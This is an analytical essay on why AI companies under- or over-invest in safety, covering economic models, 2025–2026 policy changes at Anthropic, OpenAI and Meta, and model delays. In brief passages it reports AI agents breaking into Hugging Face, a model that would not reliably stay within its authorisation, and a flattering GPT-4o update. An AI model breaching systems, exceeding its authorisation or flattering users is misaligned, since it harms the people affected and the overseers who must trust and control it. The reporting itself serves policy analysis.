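None of the reactive models covers the worst outcomes. Barth and colleagues exclude catastrophic attacks, as do Böhme and Moore. Majumdar and Chavan's defender cares only about average losses, so it treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

The worked example also assumes that the company bears the whole loss. If the company bore only a quarter, as in the first section's example, *A* would fall from 50 to 12.5, and the company would buy no extra discovery at any price above about 1.56. At a price of 3.125, it would spend nothing and half of the attacks would succeed, whereas a defender who bore the whole loss would pay for full deterrence.

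## How competition and supply chains shape safety investment

The single-defender models leave out the gain to rivals when a company delays a release and the harm to other people when it releases something unsafe. Both make the company's best choice differ from society's.

In the earlier hypothetical launch, a month of testing costs $3 million and the delay costs the company $40 million in profit. Suppose rivals pick up $30 million of that profit and customers lose $5 million by using a weaker model for a month. The total cost to society is $18 million, made up of $3 million for testing, $10 million of profit that nobody earns, and the customers' $5 million loss. If testing removes a 10% chance of an incident that does $300 million of damage, it is worth $30 million, so the delay benefits society overall. But the delay and testing cost the company $43 million. If it bears a quarter of the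 damage, testing saves it only $7.5 million, so it launches without the extra month of testing.

Either difference alone would change the decision. A company that bore all the damage would still weigh a cost of $43 million against a benefit of $30 million. If it bore only a quarter of the damage but lost no profit to rivals, it would weigh $13 million against $7.5 million.

### Selling early and patching later

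Software firms had to choose between preventing faults and fixing them later long before AI companies did. *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), by Arora, Caulkins and Telang, models a firm that decides when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers install it, and copies cost almost nothing, whereas a car maker with a faulty brake has to repair every car. If a patch costs $1 million, that is $1,000 each for 1,000 customers but 10 cents each for 10 million. The software firm therefore has a reason to release early with more faults and patch them once it has a larger market.

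August and Niculescu (2013) give other reasons to release software early. The product sells for longer before it is out of date, the firm may gain from being first, and users' error reports make faults cheaper to find and fix. They quote Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who credited such reports with helping to remove more than half the errors in Office XP.

Firms don't necessarily release too early. In Arora, Caulkins and Telang's model, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer faults, than would be best for society. This is probably because customers gain from having the product sooner, and the monopolist can't collect all of that gain. A 2003 version of the paper adds a competitor, and the firm whose product is worth more to customers then releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more faults at first and more spending on patches.

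Competition could therefore correct the monopolist's delay or lead companies to release products too early. The best release date for society is probably later for AI than for office software, because an AI fault may hurt people who never bought the product, and a patch may come too late to help them.

### A provider and the firms that build on its model

Many people use AI through a downstream firm rather than directly from the provider. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies whose chatbot could give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each side makes its decisions in a fixed order:

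1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone maximises profit, knowing what happened in the earlier steps. Only the firms pay for accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations. Each unit that a firm sells costs it

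*a* + *b* ÷ (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β,

where *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the firm's own. The cost *a* would remain even with perfect training, and *b* is the accident cost of a model with only its basic safety training, which counts as *n* = 1. A higher β means that extra data reduces accidents faster. The value of ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data carries over to the firm's particular work. If ρ is 0.5, 100 units from the provider do as much for a firm as 10 units of its own, but every firm benefits from the same 100.

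A firm adds data until another unit would cost more than it saves. If a unit costs λ, and *A* measures how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise, the firm aims for a total of

*K* = (β*bA* ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β)).

It collects whatever the provider hasn't supplied, which is *K* − *n*^ρ, or nothing if the provider's data already reaches the target.

When β is 1, the target is the square root of *bA* ÷ λ. Doubling the price of safety data divides the target by √2, to 71% of its old level. Accident costs per sale rise by 41%, because they are *b* divided by the total. Halving the price raises the target by 41% and cuts accident costs by 29%. Cheaper safety methods would therefore reduce accidents even if nobody cared more about safety.

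### How rivalry changes the firms' spending

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole gains much less. Competing firms therefore aim for more safety than would maximise their joint profit. Suppose there are five firms, β is 1, and their products are halfway between unrelated and identical. By Tsoy's formulas, each firm's safety target is then 53% above the level that would maximise joint profit.

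Tsoy also compares the firms' choice with what would be best for the provider, the firms and their customers together. By that standard, the same five firms aim about 3% too low, or about 9% too high if their products are more alike (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). The standard counts what customers gain from better and cheaper products, but not the direct harm they suffer from accidents.

More rivals can also mean less safety. In the first example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by 17%, because each sells less and has less profit to protect. Competition can therefore raise or lower safety spending, since it gives each firm a reason to have fewer accidents than its rivals but reduces the profit it can gain by doing so.

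### Why the provider invests too little

The provider's data helps every firm, so collecting it centrally can save a lot of duplicated work. But the provider pays for the data before it bargains over fees, so the firms only have to share the benefit with the provider, not repay the cost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

Suppose that *m* firms use the model, that data costs the provider and the firms the same, and that the provider captures a share φ of the benefit through a flat subscription fee. As long as the firms still collect some data themselves, the provider chooses

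*n* = (*m*φρ)^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ)).

Setting φ to 1 in the same formula gives the investment level that would be best for the provider and the firms jointly. When ρ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a provider that captures half of the benefit invests (½)², or a quarter, of that level.

The table works this out for ten firms, each with a target of 10.

| | Provider captures half the benefit | Joint optimum |
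|---|---|---|
| Provider's data | 6.25 | 25 |
| Its value to each firm | 2.5 | 5 |
| Data each firm adds | 7.5 | 5 |
| Each firm's total | 10 | 10 |

The final products are equally safe in both cases. The provider's shortfall wastes money, because the ten firms together collect 25 extra units to replace 18.75 from the provider. The shortfall leads to more accidents only if the firms don't make up the difference. Many real firms that build on a language model probably do no safety training of their own, so a shortfall would leave their customers less safe.

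Tsoy finds that the provider invests even less when it charges by the token than when it charges a subscription. A per-token fee raises the firm's cost for every sale, which leaves less profit to share.

### When higher penalties don't reach the provider

The accident cost *b* doesn't appear in the formula for the provider's investment. While the firms are still collecting data, each extra unit from the provider reduces how much they need to collect themselves, and the money this saves them depends on the price of data, not on the cost of an accident. If a regulator made accidents four times as expensive in the ten-firm example, each firm's target would double to 20 units and each would add 17.5 instead of 7.5, but the provider would still collect 6.25.

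Penalties do affect the provider's investment when no one else collects safety data. With 50 firms and the same target of 10, the provider collects about 116 units, worth 10.8 to each firm, and the firms add nothing. Doubling the accident cost raises the provider's investment to about 156 units. At that point the firms start adding their own data, and raising the penalty further again leaves the provider's investment unchanged.

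Making the provider liable may not help either. Tsoy shows that if a regulator moves part of the firms' liability to the provider without increasing the total, safety and profits stay the same because the provider charges higher fees to cover its new costs. Adding liability for the provider without reducing the firms' liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly reduces profits, and the companies may invest less.

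Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors, such as toxic answers or bad advice, that become predictably rarer with more training. Tsoy also treats accident costs as small compared with profits and assumes that extra safety data never makes a product less useful, so the model leaves out false refusals, which are a large part of the drawbacks of real safeguards. The provider in the model has no reputation to lose, which poorly describes companies as well known as OpenAI and Anthropic.

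### A weak rule that reduces safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never lowers the total safety investment behind a product. When the standard makes the provider invest more, firms cut their own investment by no more than that increase. But a very strict standard may lead firms to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reached a different result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a provider and a specialist firm first agree how to divide the revenue. The provider then builds a system with some level of safety, and the specialist adapts it and can make it safer. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each side's cost is the square of the safety improvement it makes.

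If the provider and the specialist divide the revenue equally, each improves safety by 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The provider now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 with or without help, so it does nothing to improve safety and still collects half the revenue.

The table gives the results of several rules, calculated from Laufer and colleagues' formulas for an equal split.

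| Rule | Provider's improvement | Specialist's improvement | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

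The floor of 0.49 reduces safety by only 2%, but one of 0.38 reduces it by 24%. Floors below 0.375 have no effect, because the provider earns more by contributing. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both sides get some of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone will reduce safety. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider gets a larger share.

Suitable minimum safety requirements for both companies double the safety level and raise each company's profit by a third. The companies couldn't get this result by agreement alone. Each pays the full cost of its own improvement but receives only half the revenue from it, so each would gain by doing less than it had promised. A rule that binds both removes that temptation. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

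Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, bargaining and competition. The order of moves probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides how much to invest, so it can cut back without reducing that share. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains after investing, and a less safe AI model earns it a lower fee. A provider that resets its prices with each new AI model is closer to Tsoy's case, while one with a long revenue-sharing contract is closer to Laufer and colleagues'. Both analyses assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule, which is difficult for AI.

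### A minimum budget in a simulated economy

An organisation's weak defences can also harm others it has no contract with. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulated 5,000 organisations, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In each round, an organisation invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, depending on which it expects to cost least. Each gang then picks 100 targets at random and attacks those it can afford to attack and expects to profit from.

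When the organisations chose how much to spend on security, they lost everything in all 100 runs, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs. When a rule made them spend at least 1% of their wealth on security each round, they still lost everything, but most of it went on security. With a minimum of 2%, they kept a sizeable part of their wealth and spent less on security in total than at 1%.

The difference was how quickly the defences improved. With the 2% minimum, the average chance of stopping an attack passed 70% within about ten rounds, while the gangs were still poor. They couldn't afford to attack, so the attacks stopped. With the 1% minimum, defences took about 600 rounds to become that strong. In the meantime, the gangs robbed small, weakly defended organisations and used the money to attack stronger ones. An organisation that saved money on security was therefore helping to pay for attacks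 on others, but it had no reason to take that cost into account.

Minimums of 3% to 5% also stopped the attacks but wasted money. Making insurance compulsory hardly changed the outcome, because it did not stop the gangs from growing richer.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan don't claim that their simulation is realistic. In most runs the organisations earn no income, so their wealth can only shrink. When wealth could grow by 1% a round, ransoms did little to slow it, even though defences fell to nothing. The organisations also look only one round ahead, so some of their losses may come from short-sightedness rather than a lack of coordination. The 2% figure, about twice what real organisations spend, is a poor guide to what an AI company should spend. The result is more useful as an example of how a group can do badly even when each member chooses what looks cheapest for itself.

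### Whether developers weigh safety against usefulness at all

The models in this section assume that a company picks the option with the best balance of costs and benefits. Redwood Research asks when this describes AI developers well. Its safety-usefulness trade-off model assumes that a developer spends its limited safety budget on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness they sacrifice. If that is right, people worried about AI can improve safety by inventing measures that sacrifice less usefulness, or by getting the developer to accept a larger budget.

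A developer that shares its critics' fears but is racing a rival might spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, if each gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weak in practice, because advances spread to rivals through new products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

A developer that cares less about risk than its critics do, but has to bargain with them, might also adopt the safety measures that reduce risk the most for a given cost. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes certain changes, and the company might agree up to some total cost. Since the employees choose the changes and can see whether the company makes them, they will ask for those that reduce risk the most within that limit.

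The trade-off model works badly when the pressure comes from people with other priorities or less information. Staff may object to whatever has caught their attention. Outside assessors must focus on points they can justify to their audience. Lawmakers must choose specific measures in advance, partly based on what inspectors can check, and companies may lobby to change the measures.

A hypothetical developer is willing to give up 5% of its model's usefulness. Monitoring would reduce usefulness by 1% and remove 30% of the risk, limits on access would reduce usefulness by 4% and remove another 25% of the risk, and a filter on public chats would reduce usefulness by 3% and remove only 5% of the risk. A developer that wanted to reduce risk would choose monitoring and access limits, which would remove 55% of the risk. If its critics could see only the filter, a developer that wanted to satisfy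 them would install the filter and remove 5%. Being willing to give up 10% of usefulness might not lead it to reduce the risk further, because the critics would already be satisfied.

Redwood Research thinks cases in which the developer doesn't make efficient trade-offs may be more important than those in which it does, though it gives no data on how common either is. It recommends judging a safety measure partly by how easily outsiders can verify it and whether it would work at a company that didn't sincerely want it to. This also affects how to read the results on minimum standards, because a standard helps only if it measures something that makes the product safer.

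### Whether customers pay for safety

Cost pressure matters less if customers will pay more for a safer product. Laufer and colleagues assume they will, so revenue in their model rises with safety. Tsoy explains why they might. The provider in Tsoy's model pays nothing for accidents but still invests in safety, because safer AI saves its business customers money and they pay higher fees for it. For example, a travel agency that has to honour its chatbot's promises would have good reason to pay for one that doesn't invent refund rules.

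Older software provides indirect evidence that companies respond when people can see their products' faults. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* found that public disclosure of a security flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it. Immediate disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner. Vendors may have feared losing customers, or they may have been responding to the greater danger of attack, since attackers also learn of the flaw when it is disclosed.

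In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied flaws that several vendors had in common. They found that the time a vendor took to release a patch depended on how many rivals, and how many vendors in other markets, shared the flaw. One possible reason is that customers can compare how vendors handle the same problem.

Customers of AI companies can't judge most safeguards that way. They notice a false refusal immediately, but they don't see the attacks a classifier stops. They are therefore more likely to reward a provider for cutting refusals than for preventing more misuse. This fits Leike's early examples, the popular InstructGPT and the more restricted DALL·E 2.

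Customers also have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. Suppose a firm in Tsoy's model pays for only a quarter of the harm its accidents cause. With β equal to 1, its safety target is half what it would be if the firm paid for all of it, and accidents are twice as common. In the extreme case, a business customer gains almost nothing from a classifier that keeps strangers from getting help with a biological weapon, and it may lose some legitimate answers. The provider then needs another reason to run the classifier, such as its own concern about the harm or the threat of a government order.

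## What AI companies have done under cost pressure

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each dropped or qualified a preventive measure, but each also delayed or withheld a model. This is mixed evidence on whether costs push AI companies towards too little prevention. If costs have that effect, companies would weaken their commitments as competition gets tougher and would rarely hold back a model they could sell.

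### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

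Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company blames "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

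According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that there was no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These statements are the most direct evidence for the cost argument, because the company itself gives competition as a reason for weakening a preventive commitment.

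Anthropic had other reasons too. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explains that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies would give better evidence, but more powerful models were already available by the time the studies finished.

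Some of the safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, which describes its own strictest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". That is a problem of feasibility rather than cost, but Anthropic could have kept its pledge and accepted that it might have to stop, so the cost of stopping still mattered.

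The company was more worried about future costs than current ones. It had introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it admitted that the race it feared had "not yet arisen". It promised to maintain or improve those safeguards.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models, which in the February version meant roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

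| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
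| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the case where competitive pressure is strongest. In April, Anthropic explained on its page of policy updates (2026) that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the table doesn't cover. That leaves the company to decide at the time, when the pressure to continue may be greatest.

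Anthropic replaced a binding promise with voluntary plans and more disclosure, including a report on its models' risks every three to six months. This didn't replace prevention with repair, but it could still reduce prevention later. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop its classifiers, and a company without such a deadline may put off similar work. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and now expected it to do nothing that would interfere much with its business.

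### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to change its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. After rigorously confirming this, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if:

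- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This is sound up to a point, since blocking a request achieves little if the attacker can get the same answer elsewhere. But it could justify weakening the safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempted misuse and a rival's stop 50%. The third condition would allow OpenAI to stop only 51%. The first condition is stricter, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase, and the easier it is for attackers to switch to the rival, the smaller the increase will look.

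If every company had such a clause, each could lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful company. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards but doesn't require it to, and OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was doing so. That would probably embarrass the company, giving it some reason not to use the clause.

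The same revision moved OpenAI's handling of persuasion, such as political manipulation, from prevention towards repair. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the dangers it must test for under the framework. It relies instead on usage rules, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and on investigations of misuse. It explained the change by saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, rather than by citing cost.

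The framework applies its strictest treatment only to dangers that are also "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or nobody can feasibly undo it. OpenAI therefore reserves its strongest preventive rules for cases where repair would come too late, much as the economic models recommend for a defender that can learn from smaller losses.

### Shorter testing

The Decoder noted that OpenAI published this framework shortly after press reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, had reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4.

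OpenAI says in the framework that it can now improve and release models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up, backed by occasional deeper investigations. Automated tests can try more prompts in a day than a team of people can in months, so a shorter review may still cover more known problems. People are better at noticing new problems, but they need time to do so. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update the same month. Nobody has shown that a longer review would have stopped that release, but flattery is the kind of fault that a fast, mostly automated review can miss.

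### Meta's move to user reports

Meta is a clearer example of a company moving from prevention to repair, although the case involves posts on Facebook and Instagram rather than answers from an AI model. Its automated systems used to scan for all kinds of rule-breaking. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would keep scanning for illegal and high-severity material, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but would wait for a user to report less severe violations before acting. At least one person would therefore usually have to see the harmful content first.

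Meta made the change because it was removing too many harmless posts. In December 2024 it was taking down millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, admitted that the change also meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Meta reported that mistaken enforcement in the United States fell by about half in the first quarter of 2025 from the previous quarter, but some harmful content became more common on Facebook. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a burst of harmful posts in March.

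These are Meta's own figures, and they don't show that its systems became more accurate. A company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes even if its error rate stays the same. The figures also cover only one quarter, and they compare mistakes in the United States with views across all of Facebook.

Meta said it wanted to reduce false removals, which mostly burden users, rather than its own spending on moderation. Politics may also have mattered, because Meta announced the change two weeks before the return to office of Donald Trump, who had long accused social networks of censorship. The case therefore supports the claim that friction can push a company from preventing harm to repairing it, but it is weaker evidence about financial cost. Meta also kept scanning for the most serious harms, as OpenAI did when it narrowed its framework.

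### Models that companies held back

In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its next major model, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related projects had to wait until they met a tougher security standard. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that however long it took to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

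OpenAI slowed down although Anthropic, its closest rival, saw less need to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought it could avoid pausing its most capable models by following the safeguards in its own report, though it also suspended some training and testing that summer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

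OpenAI had made a promise of this kind. Its 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. This commitment may have helped to slow the company down. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as Astra approached the threshold. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before reaching that level. A rule constrains a company only weakly if the company can rewrite it just as it starts to apply. OpenAI launched Astra in early September.

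Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is stronger evidence against the cost argument than a pause in research, because OpenAI gave up a product launch. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it may have lost some months of sales rather than the whole value of the work. Zuckerberg also said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but suggested the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

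Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A small number of partners had access to the model during that time, so Anthropic gave up only part of the market.

In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. In an essay excerpted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because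 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

The real setback from the delay may be smaller. Anthropic could make up some of the time later in development, and it kept releasing products that autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

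### Why the companies waited

OpenAI restricted Astra within weeks of learning that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It says the breach was only part of the reason, and that it was also tightening its standards as its models became more capable. The two explanations are hard to separate because the breach was itself evidence of what its models could do. If the breach was the main cause, OpenAI increased prevention only after suffering a failure, as the economic models predict for a defender that starts with too little information.

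Incidents explain Anthropic's decisions less well. It began holding back Mythos months before either company disclosed a breach. Amodei also wrote that the pretraining delay didn't follow any incident, though the company had already had several by then.

Law had some influence, mostly on what the companies published. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have started to require leading developers to create and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI has issued a separate document that relates its practices to the Californian and European rules. A published plan makes it harder for a company to weaken its safeguards unnoticed. But publishing one is much cheaper than delaying a model, and the companies still write most of the contents themselves.

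Reputation probably mattered more, especially among staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's more cautious approach to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and the breaches. At a company meeting in September, Altman discussed a possible voluntary pause alongside rival companies. This resembles Redwood Research's example of valuable employees who bargain for safety measures. Anthropic, which went public in November, had a similar reason to avoid another embarrassing failure.

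Delaying a model can also cost a company fewer sales when it lacks the computing power to serve more customers. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But the same shortage makes any safeguard that uses a lot of computing more expensive, because that computing could have served paying customers.

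The public record is biased because companies have much more reason to announce a delay they made for safety than a test they skipped. The announced delays show that companies sometimes resist cost pressure, but they can't be used to estimate how often companies give in to it.

### What businesses say stops them

Surveys cover more companies, though mostly ones that use AI rather than build the leading models. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 includes a McKinsey survey of more than 750 business leaders in 38 countries about obstacles to responsible AI. About half named gaps in knowledge and training, somewhat fewer named limited resources or budgets, and about two-fifths named uncertainty about regulation.

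Cost is therefore a common obstacle but not the most common one. The categories overlap, since a company with a larger budget could hire people who have the missing knowledge. "Responsible AI" also covers fairness, privacy and other goals besides preventing attacks or accidents, so a bank's difficulty paying for bias testing is little evidence of whether OpenAI spends enough on red teaming. For the leading developers, the closest published figure is the "low double-digit percentage" of computing that OpenAI says it uses to improve alignment. We can't tell from that figure whether cost kept the share lower than it should be.

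### Amodei's call to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two proposals need other companies or governments to take part.

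The proposal follows from the argument Anthropic used when it dropped its pledge, that a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals. In the previous section's hypothetical launch, the company's cost would fall from $43 million to about $13 million if its rivals also waited, because it would lose no profit to them. The testing would then be worth its cost to a company that bore at least 43% of the $30 million in expected damage.

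Coordination wouldn't be enough in that example, because the company bears only a quarter of the damage and would gain by launching while its rivals waited as agreed. This is a good reason for Amodei to start with outside evaluators, who could tell each company whether the others were keeping their promises.

OpenAI's leaders have made similar proposals. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce. Mink points out that Pachocki's September essay didn't set a numerical trigger for a pause, or say how long a pause would last or how it would be enforced.

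In November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. They suggested basing the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies would also have to agree on which text to test models on, because a model predicts some kinds of writing much better than others. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without falling behind.

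In the second part of his essay, also published in November, Amodei says Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. He wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work, so outsiders can't tell whether it is following even the 14-day rule.

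An American law would not apply to foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a sixth to a half of that lead, which helps explain why he also wants international cooperation.

These proposals could serve the companies' interests, because a company that already has the staff to meet a strict standard gains if smaller rivals have to meet it too. But a company that sincerely wants to be careful would also ask for common rules, so self-interest doesn't show that the proposals are bad.

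### Voluntary and binding audits

In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, whereas Illinois's SB 315 makes audits binding. The difference matters most when an audit becomes expensive or its findings would delay a launch, because a company then has the most reason to abandon a voluntary promise. A binding rule also imposes the cost on rivals that would rather avoid it, so accepting an audit no longer puts a company at a disadvantage.

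Anthropic's policy shows how much control a company keeps under a voluntary system. The policy requires outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in some circumstances, by reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, with approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval, and changed it four times between February and July 2026.

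A binding audit wouldn't necessarily lead to more prevention. If the auditor only checks whether a company has followed its own plan, the company can write a less demanding plan and pass. Anthropic already commissions a yearly review of this kind, which will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with access to Anthropic's internal schedules could confirm that it postponed training from November to January, but only a rule about how safe a model must be could have required the company to wait.
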